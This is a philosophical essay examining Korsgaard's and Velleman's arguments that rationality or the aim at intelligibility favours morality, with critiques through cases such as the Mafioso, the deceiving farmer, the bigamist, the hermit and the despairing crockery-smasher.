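In *Reply*, Korsgaard (1996) takes up her commentators' question of why people must will in accordance with a universal law. In the passages that Velleman quotes, she begins with a point Cohen had granted, that a law binds a person until she changes it. She then argues that a person can't change it at random. Someone whose will shifts with every impulse hasn't made up her mind, so she has no mind to change. Once she has made it up, she can change it only for a reason.

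Velleman complains that reasons are still too easy to create. Susan's friend could adopt the principle of dropping people who become a nuisance, and then Susan's being a nuisance would be a reason to drop her. If people can create reasons by adopting principles, requiring them to have a reason before they change their principles doesn't restrict them much.

In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea generalizes the difficulty. Making laws for oneself is redundant if standards already determine which laws one should make, and arbitrary if no such standards exist. Korsgaard can answer that morality rules some identities out, but O'Shea points out that it leaves people free to be students of German or hip-hop fans. Beyond consistency, Korsgaard gives them little help in choosing among such identities or deciding which takes precedence.

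Velleman thinks Korsgaard can avoid the charge that anything goes, because elsewhere in her work she limits what people can make up. On her considered view, a reason usually combines an impulse with a principle that endorses it. At the moment of action, the impulses are "passively confronted material." People help to form their practical identities, but forming or giving up an identity takes time, so Susan's friend can't talk herself out of the friendship while the telephone is ringing.

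Some critics doubt that desires that come from outside reason can bear on what a person should do. *The Kantian's Desire* (2025) replies, drawing on Kant's moral psychology, that reason can give desires their importance in deliberation without producing them. Korsgaard needs something like this, since people who could also invent their desires could again create any reason they liked.

### The Mafioso's obligations

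Limiting people in this way has a drawback, as another of Cohen's examples shows. He describes a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. If practical identities create obligations, his apparently obliges him to be ruthless when he is tempted to show mercy.

Korsgaard holds that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, because "it is the endorsement that does the normative work." She admits that it would be tidier, and would spare her trouble from critics, to say that he only feels obliged. But she also thinks that his obligations would not survive enough reflection. If he asked himself why strength and honour mattered, he would find that they mattered only because his own humanity did. This would commit him to valuing humanity in general, and so to giving up his role in the mob.

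Velleman argues that this makes Korsgaard's view concessive too, whether or not she would call it that. If the code can oblige the Mafioso to be ruthless when he is tempted to be merciful, it can also give him ordinary reasons to kill when he isn't tempted. His humanity counts against the killing only indirectly, by giving him a reason to stop being a mobster and so become someone without those reasons.

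In Kant's own theory, a killer has to will a principle of killing each time he kills, and the contradiction in willing such a principle stands in his way. Korsgaard's Mafioso adopted his principle years ago and hasn't revoked it. Velleman thinks the Mafioso therefore doesn't need to will it again when he pulls the trigger, and never runs into the contradiction. Korsgaard could make him face it by having him adopt his identity afresh with every act. But then he could also adopt a different identity with every act, and almost anything would be permitted. Velleman suspects that she can't both keep people from inventing their reasons and guarantee that moral reasons always override the others.

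Velleman assumes that Korsgaard wants to condemn the Mafioso's particular murders without qualification, so he sets aside the reading on which only the Mafioso's way of life is wrong. She would condemn the murders even though the only way to reason with the murderer is to coax him gradually out of his identity. Rationality then requires the Mafioso to do what he has most reason to do, whereas morality requires him to act only on reasons that he could rationally have, although there is no one decent identity that he would have to adopt instead.

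With the gun already in his hand, the Mafioso might suddenly drop it and walk away for good. Velleman admires this but won't call it rational, all things considered. The Mafioso's commitments rule out even toying with the idea of betrayal. To consider it, he has to pretend for a moment that he is just a human being with no ties to the mob, deciding from scratch what to be. Velleman calls this "an irrational leap to a greater rationality." It gives the Mafioso a way out that the lazy man in his "rational dead end" seemed to lack. But it also means that, for some people, their own reasons count against the step that would make them more rational.

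### Does Korsgaard concede it?

Mitchell-Yellin (2016), in *Deep Reflection*, defends Korsgaard as an orthodox Kantian, for whom moral obligations are inescapable and override all else. He argues that Cohen and Velleman both overlook the role of inadequate reflection in wrongdoing. On this defence, the Mafioso is already committed to an obligation that outweighs his code, but he hasn't reflected enough to notice it. Mitchell-Yellin also accuses Velleman of conflating his own view of human agency with Korsgaard's theory of practical identity.

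The accusation has some force. On Velleman's own theory, a self-conception is largely a fact about a person, which he can change only slowly and which fixes his reasons whether he likes it or not. Korsgaard treats the will as more active. In a passage that Velleman quotes, she holds that to regard her present act as an act of her will, she must claim that her reason for it would be valid on other occasions too. If that is true of every act, the Mafioso reaffirms his principle with every shot, and any contradiction in the principle can still be found. He can reaffirm it without being able to invent a new identity each time, just as a married couple can renew their vows without being free to write any vows they please. So Korsgaard seems to have an option that Velleman leaves out.

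Her admission that the Mafioso has real obligations doesn't settle the matter either, because stronger reasons can outweigh real obligations. A surgeon who has promised to be home for dinner has a real obligation to leave the hospital, but should stay if a patient is bleeding on the operating table.

Velleman relies partly on Korsgaard's remark that the rest of us should be trying to bring the Mafioso to a place from which he can see that he can't go on with this kind of life. Velleman infers that the Mafioso now lacks sufficient reason to hold his fire. But a person can have a reason that he isn't in a position to see, which is roughly Mitchell-Yellin's point about reflection. So Velleman probably hasn't shown that Korsgaard must agree with him. His concessive view doesn't need her agreement, though, and it fits his own account of reasons better than it fits hers.

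### Husbands and mobsters with nothing to reconcile

Velleman is careful to criticize the form of the husband's motives, not their content. The husband's fault as a reasoner is that his motives conflict, whatever the conflict is about. The comparison with equations illustrates this. The equations x + y = 10 and x + y = 12 have no joint solution, while x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 have the solution x = 6 and y = 4. Both results hold whatever x and y stand for, whether x is a number of kind acts or a number of killings.

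Now suppose the husband divorces his wife. He feels as little for her as before, but his coldness no longer conflicts with a commitment. Velleman allows for this when he grants that people can lose their reasons for being nice, and the result seems right if the coldness amounts to not calling her on her birthday. But suppose the husband also emptied the bank account when he left, leaving her with three children and the rent due. That is worse than any of his unkindness during the marriage, even though his motives now conflict less.

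Even a husband who stays may have no conflict. Velleman infers that there must be one, since something gives the man a reason to be married to a woman he dislikes. But a bully may stay because he enjoys having someone at home to belittle, in which case his hostility is itself a reason to stay married. Another man may stay for the house and put up with his wife's company. Williams's few lines of dialogue fit either man about as well as they fit the conflicted husband Velleman describes. Velleman's inference works for a husband who wants the kind of marriage that his hostility spoils, but nothing in the example shows that Williams's husband wants this.

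People who have done nothing wrong can also have conflicting desires. Someone who wants both riches and a contemplative life harms nobody by wanting them, but if conflict is what makes a person irrational, he is irrational and the contented bully isn't. A wrongdoer who does have a conflict, like the blackmailer with scruples, can often end it by giving up either the wrongdoing or the scruples.

To maintain that everyone who does wrong is irrational, then, Velleman needs to find a conflict in every wrongdoer, including a villain who has no ordinary inner conflict. The husband's conflict is between two projects that he happens to have, and another man could have only one of them. The Mafioso's conflict, which Velleman takes from Korsgaard, is supposed to be between being a mobster and being a person at all. If the Mafioso has no ordinary source of conflict, such as religion, squeamishness,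 or a daughter he hopes to keep out of the business, then Velleman's claim that he is irrational depends on whether Korsgaard is right that his humanity commits him to valuing other people's humanity.

Eric Brown (2013), in a master's thesis on Korsgaard, sets out her argument in roughly these steps:

1. A person needs reasons in order to act, and gets them from practical identities such as friend or citizen.
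2. She could give up any one of these identities, but she could not give up all of them and still have reasons.
3. Her need for some identity or other comes from her being human, that is, a creature that reflects on its impulses and can't act without reasons.
4. So if she takes any of her identities seriously, she must value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are by nature shareable between people, so she must value the humanity of others as well.

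Cohen denies that merely acting for reasons commits anyone to so much. Allan Gibbard attacks the inference to valuing one's own humanity with the example of an ascetic, who values resisting the cravings of the flesh. Nobody can resist cravings without having them, but it seems odd to conclude that the ascetic values having them. Eric Brown accepts that conclusion, since the ascetic values resisting something. Gibbard seems more persuasive. A doctor may value curing malaria, which she can't do unless someone has it, but she would be delighted if nobody ever did. Similarly, the Mafioso might value honour without valuing the capacity for reflection that lets him live by a code.

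The step to other people looks weaker still. Korsgaard supports it with the example of a victim who asks his tormentor, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor understands the words, imagines himself in the victim's place, and sees that he would then think his own tormentor had a reason to stop. Korsgaard infers that the victim has made himself an end for his tormentor. Eric Brown agrees that words in a familiar language force a listener to take some notice of them, but he finds the rest of the inference poorly supported. The Mafioso has presumably heard and understood men begging, yet he still does wrong.

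Cohen also doubts that people generally experience wrongdoing as a threat to who they are. Downing's blog post on the exchange reports Cohen's observation that doing something he considers wrong can be quite typical of him. Downing thinks that Cohen and Korsgaard mean different things by identity. Cohen means a person's loyalties, including loyalties to particular people, while Kantians mean a person's identity as a free and rational agent. This explains why they misunderstand each other, but it also shows that the Mafioso would barely notice a threat to his identity in the Kantian sense. Sparing an informer would threaten his identity in Cohen's sense far more than shooting the informer would.

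Even if the argument succeeds, valuing humanity may not be enough. In *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, Étienne Brown argues that someone could value humanity as an end, accept that it creates obligations, and still put the obligations of his other identities first. Brown uses an example from the French philosopher Vincent Descombes to criticise the Aristotelian view that each role has its own built-in end, but the example also shows what such a ranking could look like. A university rector who belongs to the Nazi party thinks that he serves both roles by helping the party's leader. Descombes replies that the man misunderstands a rector's job, which is to promote learning. But another rector could know this and still decide that being a good Nazi matters more to him. Brown finds nothing in Descombes's account to show that this second rector makes a rational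 mistake.

This is a problem for Velleman in particular because he thinks conflicting commitments are irrational on the ground that they make it hard to cope with one's reasons. Commitments with a settled order of priority don't make this hard. If the Mafioso puts the mob first and humanity a distant second, he knows what to do whenever they collide. He may even cope better than a decent man who has never worked out whether his job or his family comes first.

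Some philosophers would accept that consistency can do no more than this. O'Shea describes Sharon Street's view that what a person has reason to do depends on her own judgements, and that there need be no reasons common to everyone. Street allows that a person can't coherently require herself both to always maximise profit and to never profit from unsafe working conditions. But a factory owner who holds both principles can become consistent by giving up the one about safety. Graves, who otherwise builds on Korsgaard's theory, also concludes that removing incompatible commitments can't by itself account for moral obligation.

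Velleman might appeal to the separation of morality from rationality and say that the unconflicted Mafioso is perfectly rational but his murders are still wrong. But he would have to give up the claim that all wrongdoers are irrational. He would also need a new account of what makes the murders wrong, because he ties morality to acting only on reasons that one could rationally have. If being this Mafioso is not irrational, his reasons for murder meet that condition.

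## The deceiver, who has to be understood by others

A Mafioso who has settled his priorities has no inner conflict for Velleman to appeal to, but he still has to deal with other people. Such dealings give Velleman his strongest reason for thinking that the aim at intelligibility tends to favor morality. People who interact have to make sense of one another, and Velleman thinks that honest, repeatable and shared ways of acting make it easier for them to understand both each other and themselves.

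Velleman's most careful argument for honesty is in "The Centered Self", an essay in *Self to Self* that first appeared in 2006. He wants to explain why people who are "grounded" or "centered" are also trustworthy. He begins with a cat, which can discover that the tail it is chasing is its own but, he thinks, has no idea of being a particular creature in the world. A person does have this idea, so he can look at himself as others do and wonder what this person is up to. People dislike being puzzled in this way, and they avoid it by doing what makes sense to them.

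### Two farmers and a harvest

Velleman applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation. Suppose two farmers could help with each other's harvest. To use made-up numbers, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 5. If both help, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains nothing. But whatever the other farmer does, each is better off by 2 if he stays at home. They have not met before and will not meet again, nobody punishes cheats, and each knows only the payoffs and that the other is rational. Velleman leaves out friendship and conscience to see what a rational agent could manage without them.

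One farmer might say, "I will cooperate if you will." For this to help, he must be able to form an intention that will control what he does later and show the other farmer that he has formed it. Velleman calls these the problems of commitment and credibility. Neither problem seems solvable if practical reasoning only compares advantages and disadvantages, because the farmer benefits from being believed but would be worse off keeping his word.

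Velleman's solution to the problem of credibility goes roughly as follows:

1. Each farmer knows that the other is rational, which on Velleman's theory means that he tends to do things he can understand himself doing.
2. The offer makes no sense as a means to anything. The listener can see that the speaker would gain by defaulting, so he won't believe the offer, and the speaker knows this.
3. But people also say things simply because they think them. Someone who knows that there is leftover chili in the fridge may blurt this out when asked, even though he wanted it for himself. Intentions come with a similar tendency.
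4. The offer would therefore make sense to the speaker if he really intended to cooperate and was expressing his intention.
5. So the listener has grounds for believing that he does intend it.

This may seem to defeat itself, because a listener who believes such offers gives the speaker a motive to lie. Velleman replies that the motive is unstable. The listener can foresee it and stop believing, which makes lying pointless. But then the listener has grounds to believe again, and so on. A liar can at most describe himself as "taking a shot at being trusted." A speaker who just says what he intends avoids this cycle and so understands himself better, which on Velleman's theory makes sincerity more rational.

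The farmer thus chooses between two ways of thinking about his offer before he chooses whether to be honest. The philosopher David Gauthier had also argued that rational people face a choice of this kind, between always maximising their own gains and accepting some constraints. Velleman objects that Gauthier's agent can judge these principles only by whichever one he chose last. Velleman's own agent has a separate standard, because he already wants to understand what he is doing.

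The spiral may trouble the liar less than Velleman suggests, though. An honest offer and a lying one consist of the same words, so the listener is equally likely to believe either. Call that probability *p*. If the listener believes the offer and helps, an honest farmer gains 3 and a liar gains 5. If he doesn't believe it, neither gains anything. An honest offer is therefore worth 3*p* on average and a lie 5*p*, so the lie is worth more whenever *p* is above zero. The liar can't work out what *p* is, but he doesn't need to know it to understand why he is lying, just as someone can understand why he bought a raffle ticket without knowing how many others were sold.

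The spiral also arises only if the listener knows what the speaker stands to gain and reasons as well as he does. A roofer who tells a widow that her sound roof needs replacing doesn't face the spiral if she knows nothing about roofs, and swindlers tend to look for victims who know as little.

### Keeping one's word to oneself

The farmer also needs a reason to turn up at his neighbour's field once the neighbour has helped him. Velleman answers that although the farmer will never meet this neighbour again, he will go on dealing with himself. Buying a plane ticket for next month, for example, makes sense only if he can count on himself to take the trip. He can count on himself only if he generally does what he intended, so carrying out today's intentions gives him grounds for relying on tomorrow's.

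Velleman uses the same idea to solve a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A mind-reader offers you a million dollars to form the intention to drink a toxin that will make you painfully but temporarily ill. He pays as soon as he detects the intention, after which you seem to have every reason not to drink. Velleman imagines the mind-reader making the offer many times. If you took the money the first time and poured the toxin away, you would know this the second time and could no longer sincerely intend to drink.

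This is a plausible reason for carrying out intentions, but that isn't the same as keeping promises. A farmer who promises to help, but intends all along to stay at home and then does, has carried out his intention. He can rely on himself completely. So Velleman's case against false promises depends on his solution to the problem of credibility, which is the more doubtful of the two.

Velleman's claims for the whole argument are modest. He thinks the rational pressure toward sincerity can be outweighed when someone could gain or lose a great deal, so that it can make sense to lie even if the chance of success is small. In his view, these pressures gently favour the growth of the social, emotional and moral resources that he took away from the farmers at the start, but they aren't enough to resolve real dilemmas. He argues only that people can make cooperating rational by exchanging honest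 commitments, not that it is rational in itself.

### From an honest offer to a way of life

Velleman sketches how this growth might go. A person can drop ends that conflict with his other ends, adopt general policies, and take up norms that he applies to other people as well as himself. Each step lets him explain more of his conduct with fewer ideas. He can also understand himself better if he can explain his behaviour the way he explains everyone else's. The same is true of everyone else, so they all have some reason to converge on a view of how "we" live.

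*How We Get Along* extends this into an account of why morality is rational. According to Hazlett, its central claim is that people achieve intelligibility more simply and reliably by collaborating honestly in scenarios they all recognise and can repeat. A barber and a customer, for example, have never discussed what a haircut involves, but each knows what the other is doing and what comes next. If the customer started cutting the barber's hair, neither would know how to go on.

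In the passages that Walden quotes, Velleman expects practical reasoning to produce, "in the very long run," a way of life in which people share values and scenarios, make few private exceptions, have little occasion for deception, draw no unnecessary distinctions among persons, and have something recognisable as a conscience. He describes it as having universality, transparency and mutuality, which mean roughly that the same rules hold for everyone, people can see what others are doing, and they acknowledge a common interest in understanding one another.

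The book also discusses a blood feud, which Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, cites as an example of the same line of thought as "The Centered Self". A feud could illustrate it in the following way. Suppose two families have been killing each other's sons for generations, and one of them offers a truce. If the offer is a trick, the family making it has to guess how much its enemies suspect, and how far they expect it to have allowed for their suspicions. If the family wants peace and says so, its members at least know what they are doing.

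But a feud is also one of the more intelligible relations two families can have. Everyone knows whose turn it is to retaliate, what a killing means and what will follow. The rules are the same for both sides, and both sides understand them. So a feud has a fair amount of universality, transparency and mutuality, and a son who declined to avenge his father would baffle his enemies as much as his relatives. Peace might eventually be easier for both families to understand, but only after they had learned how to live in it.

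### Between Kant and Williams

In *Foundations*, Velleman (2009) opens the chapter defending the theory's claim to objectivity with a passage from Bernard Williams. Williams describes Kant's idea that a demand is objective if any rational agent must accept it in order to be a rational agent at all. He finds the idea perfectly intelligible but doesn't think that the fundamental demands of morality are like this. Velleman holds that the aim at intelligibility is inescapable in roughly this way, and that it supports morality without requiring it. Unlike Williams, he doesn't make the rationality of morality depend on whether someone happens to care about others, but he also rejects Kant's view that rationality guarantees it. Cambridge University Press gives his label for this position as "Kinda Kantian metaethics."

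On this reading the aim is weakly normative. It gives some rational support to moral ways of acting without making every alternative irrational, just as a wish to save time supports taking the motorway without making it irrational to take the coast road. The support is weak partly because other things that matter to the agent can outweigh it. It also mainly supports ways of life over a long period, so it may not help someone decide what to do today. The son who is expected to avenge his father doesn't live in a peaceful valley, though he might agree that everyone would understand themselves better in one.

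Velleman didn't adopt this modesty to rescue the pro-moral claim from critics. He had once been closer to Kant, before concessive Kantianism tempted him, but he attached the disclaimers to his argument about honesty when he first published it, three years before *How We Get Along*. In 2000 he had already allowed that a boy's practical reason may condone his lie.

Walden notes that Velleman later backed away from even the "Kinda Kantian" project because he came to think that agency varies too much from one society to another. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman (2015) denies that any morality is universally valid and holds that there are only local ones. Even so, he describes the foundations of his relativism as "also foundations for pro-moral values." He seems to have kept the idea that human communities lean toward morality of some kind, but given up the hope that they all lean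 toward the same one.

### The burglar's accomplice

Hinchman accepts that people can't govern themselves without a fairly stable understanding of what they are doing, but he denies that deceit makes this any harder. He thinks Velleman wrongly assumes that a plan can make full sense to the planner only if it would make sense to anyone who understood it, including the victim. Hinchman agrees that somebody else must be able to make sense of the plan, but that person could be an accomplice.

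A man dresses as a gas inspector to get into a house while his sister waits in the van. He would have no reason to go on if the householder saw through him, but his sister's knowing the plan does it no harm. Hinchman thinks the deceiver doesn't even need a real accomplice, because it is enough that he could imagine explaining the plan to one. He concludes that Velleman hasn't given "the slightest reason to disprefer" dishonesty.

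Hinchman finds a similar third party in the commitments people make to themselves. He thinks a woman who resolves to do something in June answers to a still later self, who will look back on both the resolution and the act. He argues, against Korsgaard, that she needn't share any general principle with the self who acts in June. If he is right, a woman who resolves to embezzle in June and expects to look back on it contentedly in August can apparently commit herself as firmly as anyone.

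Velleman could reply that the sister, as an accomplice, will want to know why the householder would fall for the plan. If the householder knows what her brother is after and is just as clever as he is, she can't predict what will happen either. This helps Velleman a little in the case of the farmers, but the sister would still understand what her brother was trying to do, and so would he. Velleman himself grants that a liar can understand himself as taking a shot at being trusted, so the two philosophers disagree only about how much clarity the liar loses, and a burglar with a convincing uniform loses little.

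Even if Hinchman is right about Velleman's argument, there may be another small reason to prefer honesty. The burglar has to keep track of both the truth and what he has told people, whereas an honest inspector has only one account of himself to remember. Other things being equal, that makes it easier for the inspector to understand himself, though a person with a good memory might hardly notice the difference.

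### Thirty years with two families

Velleman relies more heavily on people's need for one another in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*. He claims in the central chapter that human beings have both a practical need and a psychological drive to live in personal contact with others. To do this, they have to interpret people quickly, which they do by assuming that others believe and want much the same things as they do. Each person also has to be easy to interpret, so he had better mostly fit this assumption. Velleman allows for harmless oddities such as collecting bottle caps. He also says that people can get away with being deceptive or inscrutable only as a rare exception, because otherwise nobody will deal with them as persons.

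A bigamist who has kept a family in each of two cities for thirty years is not inscrutable to his wives. Both believe that he travels for work, and each has an explanation of him that fits everything she sees. Much of it is true, since he does love his children, hate opera and worry about money. People might well avoid a man they couldn't understand, but they have no reason to if they mistakenly think they understand him. The need to be interpretable makes the bigamist honest about his dislike of opera, but not about his other family.

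Velleman's theory gives the bigamist a reason to continue deceiving. Velleman says that someone with strong motives for lying has reason to be uninterpretable to others in some respects, because otherwise he would become uninterpretable to "the minimal community consisting of himself." If the bigamist confessed for no reason he could name, his own confession would puzzle him. Honesty would make his life simpler, since he would no longer have to remember what he had told each wife. But he would probably lose both families, and with them most of what he understands about his life.

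### Cruelty that everyone understands

The bigamist at least has to hide what he does, but members of a gang or a cruel society can be entirely open with one another. Velleman's relativism is also more permissive toward them than his earlier work was. He discusses the Kikuyu, who accept female circumcision, and the Mbuti, who reject it. He thinks both may be right, because each group speaks about what is wrong for its own members.

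Velleman explains this by comparing reasons to weights. A rock has weight only where there is gravity, and a consideration counts as a reason only within a community whose members have converged on certain attitudes. In a community that admires wealth, someone's wealth is a reason to admire him. Some norms, such as the norm of making oneself understandable, hold in every community because interpretation depends on them. He denies that any moral norm is one of them.

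Velleman still assumes that we can recognise the customs of every actual community as a version of morality, though perhaps a "horrifically" misguided one. One reason is that human nature limits the attitudes people can share, since everyone dislikes pain and separation. Another is that customs converge without anyone managing the process, and he thinks such unplanned coordination tends to favour arrangements that benefit everyone involved.

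In *Sociality and Solitude*, a later chapter of the book, he accepts that there could be "moral black holes", ways of life with nothing like a distinction between right and wrong. He hopes to show only that they are very distant from any human way of life. To do this, he appeals to the ways humans naturally value one another as persons, which he says are rooted in human nature and not in the requirements of pure practical reason. This makes the lean toward morality more believable for humans, but it also means that the aim at intelligibility doesn't produce the lean by itself. An agent that had the aim but lacked human nature, such as an artificial agent with no need to cooperate, might not lean toward morality at all. Walden makes a related complaint about *How We Get Along*, that the push toward transparency and mutuality might have had large exceptions if human psychology or culture had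 developed differently.

Even among humans, the claim about mutual benefit depends on who coordinates with whom. Members of a gang that robs migrants coordinate with one another and not with the migrants, so the gang's customs may suit everyone who helped shape them. Walden suspects that exclusive and insulated practices would serve self-understanding better than open ones. This seems right, since twelve men who grew up on the same street probably understand one another better than the citizens of a large and tolerant city do.

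A slave-owning society is no better a case for Velleman. Owners and slaves have to understand each other because they deal with each other every day, and they can do so very well. A slave learns to read his owner's moods because his safety depends on it, and the owner has no trouble recognising fear. The slave's problem is that he has no power to refuse, and better mutual understanding wouldn't give him any.

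Velleman does leave room for criticism. A community's other customs may give it reasons to abandon a cruel one, and outsiders can point out those reasons. But he doesn't think outsiders can assume that such reasons exist.

A reviewer of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* asks what positive reason there is to deny that exploitation, for example, could count as at least somewhat wrong everywhere. Part of Velleman's answer is that reasons have weight only within a community, which he considers the more profound obstacle to moral disagreement. He also argues that different communities recognise different kinds of action, so they have no common list of acts to agree or disagree about. This second argument is convincing for something like making an arrest, which nobody can do where there is no law. It is much less convincing for hurting someone who is begging you to stop, because any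 community whose members can interpret one another at all will know what that is.

### The hermit upstream

This argument assumes that the agent has some use for other people's understanding. Suppose a hermit lives at the head of a valley and poisons the river because he wants the villages below to be empty. He never speaks to the villagers and doesn't want to, so shared scenarios don't help him, and he fully understands what he is doing. If the aim at intelligibility pushes him toward morality, as Velleman thinks it tends to, it can do so only through whatever human sympathy he has left.

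Walden tries to close this gap by arguing that being an agent itself involves other people. To act, a person must have beliefs and intentions about particular things in the world. Walden imagines Nigel, who wants to blow up Windsor Castle but has a bad guidebook that confuses it with Buckingham Palace, so all his preparations concern the palace. Nigel's conviction that he is plotting against Windsor Castle doesn't make it so. His intention depends on facts that other people could in principle observe, and Walden argues that these facts amount to an intention only within the practice of interpreting people. He concludes that someone is an agent only if a fully informed interpreter could make sense of them.

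The hermit passes this test, since anyone who watched him long enough would know what he was doing to the river. So Walden needs further steps. He argues that an agent who reflects on his actions must be sensitive to the conditions that make them possible, including the condition that others can interpret him. He compares this condition to the rules of baseball. A batter who recognises no umpire isn't really playing, and Walden thinks a reflective agent must likewise recognise other people's authority to judge whether he makes sense.

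Finally, Walden argues that people interpret one another with their whole power of reasoning, including their moral judgement, so nobody can consistently respect others as interpreters while ignoring their complaints. A mugger's victim may understand him completely, but the mugger must still give weight to the victim's objection to being robbed.

If this worked, it would remedy what Walden most dislikes in Velleman's account, that other people matter only because they help the agent understand himself. The hermit would also owe the villagers a hearing, even though he doesn't need them. But the comparison with an umpire is doubtful. An umpire's call normally makes the batter out, whereas Walden admits that an interpreter who can't make sense of someone may only be missing information. It is hard to believe that the hermit's intention to poison the river depends on anyone's authority to judge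 it.

Walden also leaves open how much weight the victim's objection has. He allows that the mugger might have stronger reasons to carry on. If so, the mugger could give the objection its due weight and still take the wallet.

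## People with a single pointless or monstrous end

Most people can see some appeal in the mugger's wish for money and the hermit's wish for a valley to himself. Philosophers have also imagined people whose ends have no evident appeal. If some ends make no sense in themselves, nobody could make sense of pursuing them, however well they fitted his picture of himself. The aim at intelligibility would then exclude more ends than its critics suppose.

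### Grass, mud and radios

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls describes an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life it would be rational for them to follow, and he uses the example to show what this definition implies. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as that the man counts grass to avoid people. But if the man really enjoys only this, and nobody can change it, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

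Elizabeth Anscombe was less accommodating in *Intention* (1957). She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he just wants it. His listeners will try to find out what he thinks is desirable about having the mud. If there is nothing, Anscombe thinks they will have to dismiss him as a babbling loon. She said much the same of a man who spreads all his green books on the roof for no particular reason. She used the mud to show that a person can't intelligibly want just anything. He must eventually be able to answer "What's the good of it?" by saying what is desirable about the object.

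In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man in an odd state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't do it to hear anything or to achieve anything else. Quinn uses the example to attack the idea that a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, and that such dispositions give people reasons. If that were true, the man would have a reason to turn on the radios, and Quinn thinks he has none.

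These philosophers relied on different standards of intelligibility. On an explanatory standard, an end is intelligible if the agent's psychology explains why he pursues it. Velleman uses this standard, since by "making sense" he means being explicable. On an evaluative standard, the agent must also see the end as good or desirable in some way.

Rawls's man easily passes the explanatory standard. His love of counting grass explains why he is on his knees in the park and why he took up work that leaves his afternoons free. He may pass the evaluative standard too, because he can say that counting is pleasant. But suppose he gets no pleasure from it and has nothing to say in its favour. He still knows that he wants to count grass above all else and can explain his days by that desire, but he no longer sees anything good in what he does.

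The radio man does less well on the explanatory standard. He can predict what his hand will do, but he understands little about why. Explaining his behaviour by a disposition to turn on radios is a little like Molière's doctor explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. Monomania, in which a single end organises a whole life, explains much more, so it meets Velleman's standard better than an isolated urge does. If the radio man sold his house to buy broken radios, learned to repair them and chose his friends for their radios, each thing he did would help to explain the others.

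### Satan and the broken crockery

The guise of the good is the old doctrine that people act only for what they see as good in some respect. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that it describes only earnest agents and leaves out those who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk."

There is a respectable reason for holding the doctrine. Velleman takes an example from Donald Davidson, in which a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve its taste. This desire, together with his belief that sage will improve the taste, explains why he adds it. But the desire and belief seem to justify adding it only if the desire includes a thought such as "improving the taste is desirable". Davidson therefore treated desires as something like judgements of value.

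Velleman replies that desire, like fantasy, lacks the kind of aim that belief has. Someone who fantasises about rain isn't trying to get anything right, so his fantasy gives him no grounds for taking an umbrella. To desire something is to regard it as something to be brought about. This would amount to a judgement of value only if desiring it also involved trying to be correct about whether it should be brought about.

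Velleman sees no reason to think that it does. Desiring differs from wishing in that people desire only what seems attainable. A man can wish that he had never been born, but he can't desire this in the sense that could lead him to act on it.

If Velleman is right, desires can be perverse in a way that beliefs can't. Nobody can believe the proposition "I am five inches taller than I really am," because anyone who understands it can see that it is false. But a person in a self-destructive mood can want something because it will harm him.

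Velleman uses the example of Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who cries after his defeat, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thought that Satan could make sense of this by condemning good as slavish and inglorious. The good he sees in evil would then be his own unbroken liberty. Velleman objects that this Satan still loves the good, since he only wants liberty and glory, and calls him "a rather sappy Satan." In Velleman's view, a Satan who came to think that evil was truly good would be a well-intentioned fool, whereas the real Satan wants what he rightly believes to be unworthy of approval.

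Milton's next lines favour Anscombe, though. Satan adds that through evil he will at least hold a divided empire with the king of Heaven, and he sounds as if he is consoling himself with half a kingdom. *Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) offers another reading, on which he loves success in action rather than good or evil. But an agent can succeed at anything, so a love of success gives him no more reason to choose evil than any other aim.

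Velleman's better example is a man in despair after some disappointment. The man draws the curtains, refuses invitations and smashes some crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, which seems to him as ridiculous as any other project. If smashing crockery struck him as a good thing to do, even for someone in despair, he would avoid it. He smashes it because doing so seems worthless, and doing something worthless makes sense to him in his mood. Velleman concludes that a person can care about doing what makes sense without caring about the good.

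Defenders of the guise of the good have not conceded these cases. Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, argues that to the extent that people can act under the guise of the bad, this doesn't contradict the doctrine. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?*, uses Kierkegaard's account of demonic despair, along with Anscombe, to argue against Velleman. The case against Velleman is much older. Augustine asked who would believe that a man had committed murder simply for the sake of committing murder.

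*The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear* goes beyond Augustine by claiming that "this is utterly bad, but I intend it" expresses contradictory commitments, just as "this is wrong, but I believe it" does. But the second remark is paradoxical because believing involves trying to get the truth right. The first would be paradoxical in the same way only if intending involved trying to get value right, and Velleman would deny that it does. The man smashing plates could say that what he was doing was utterly bad, and nobody who had seen his face would think he had misspoken.

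So Velleman probably shows that people sometimes act without seeing anything good in what they do. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that the aim at intelligibility will exclude bad ends, because he deliberately kept that aim separate from value. Alex Gregory notes that Velleman still seems to accept something like a "guise of reasons", on which people want to act only in ways they believe they have reason to act. If reasons depended on value, this might reconnect the aim with value. But Velleman writes in the same passage that he would rather speak of what makes sense than of what is justified, and his Satan has plenty of reasons if Satan's hatred explains what he does.

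### Dave kneels in the road

The example of despair persuades partly because everyone knows what despair is like. It is less clear that a person can make sense of an act when nothing about it would appeal to anyone, even in despair.

Boswell's *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (2018) begins with a man called Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming. It occurred to him that he should kneel in the road and let it hit him, and he knelt. "It seemed to make perfect sense to me," he said later. He wasn't depressed, as far as he remembered, and had never considered suicide. The driver stopped in time and demanded to know what he was doing. Dave couldn't say, and about 25 years later he still had no explanation.

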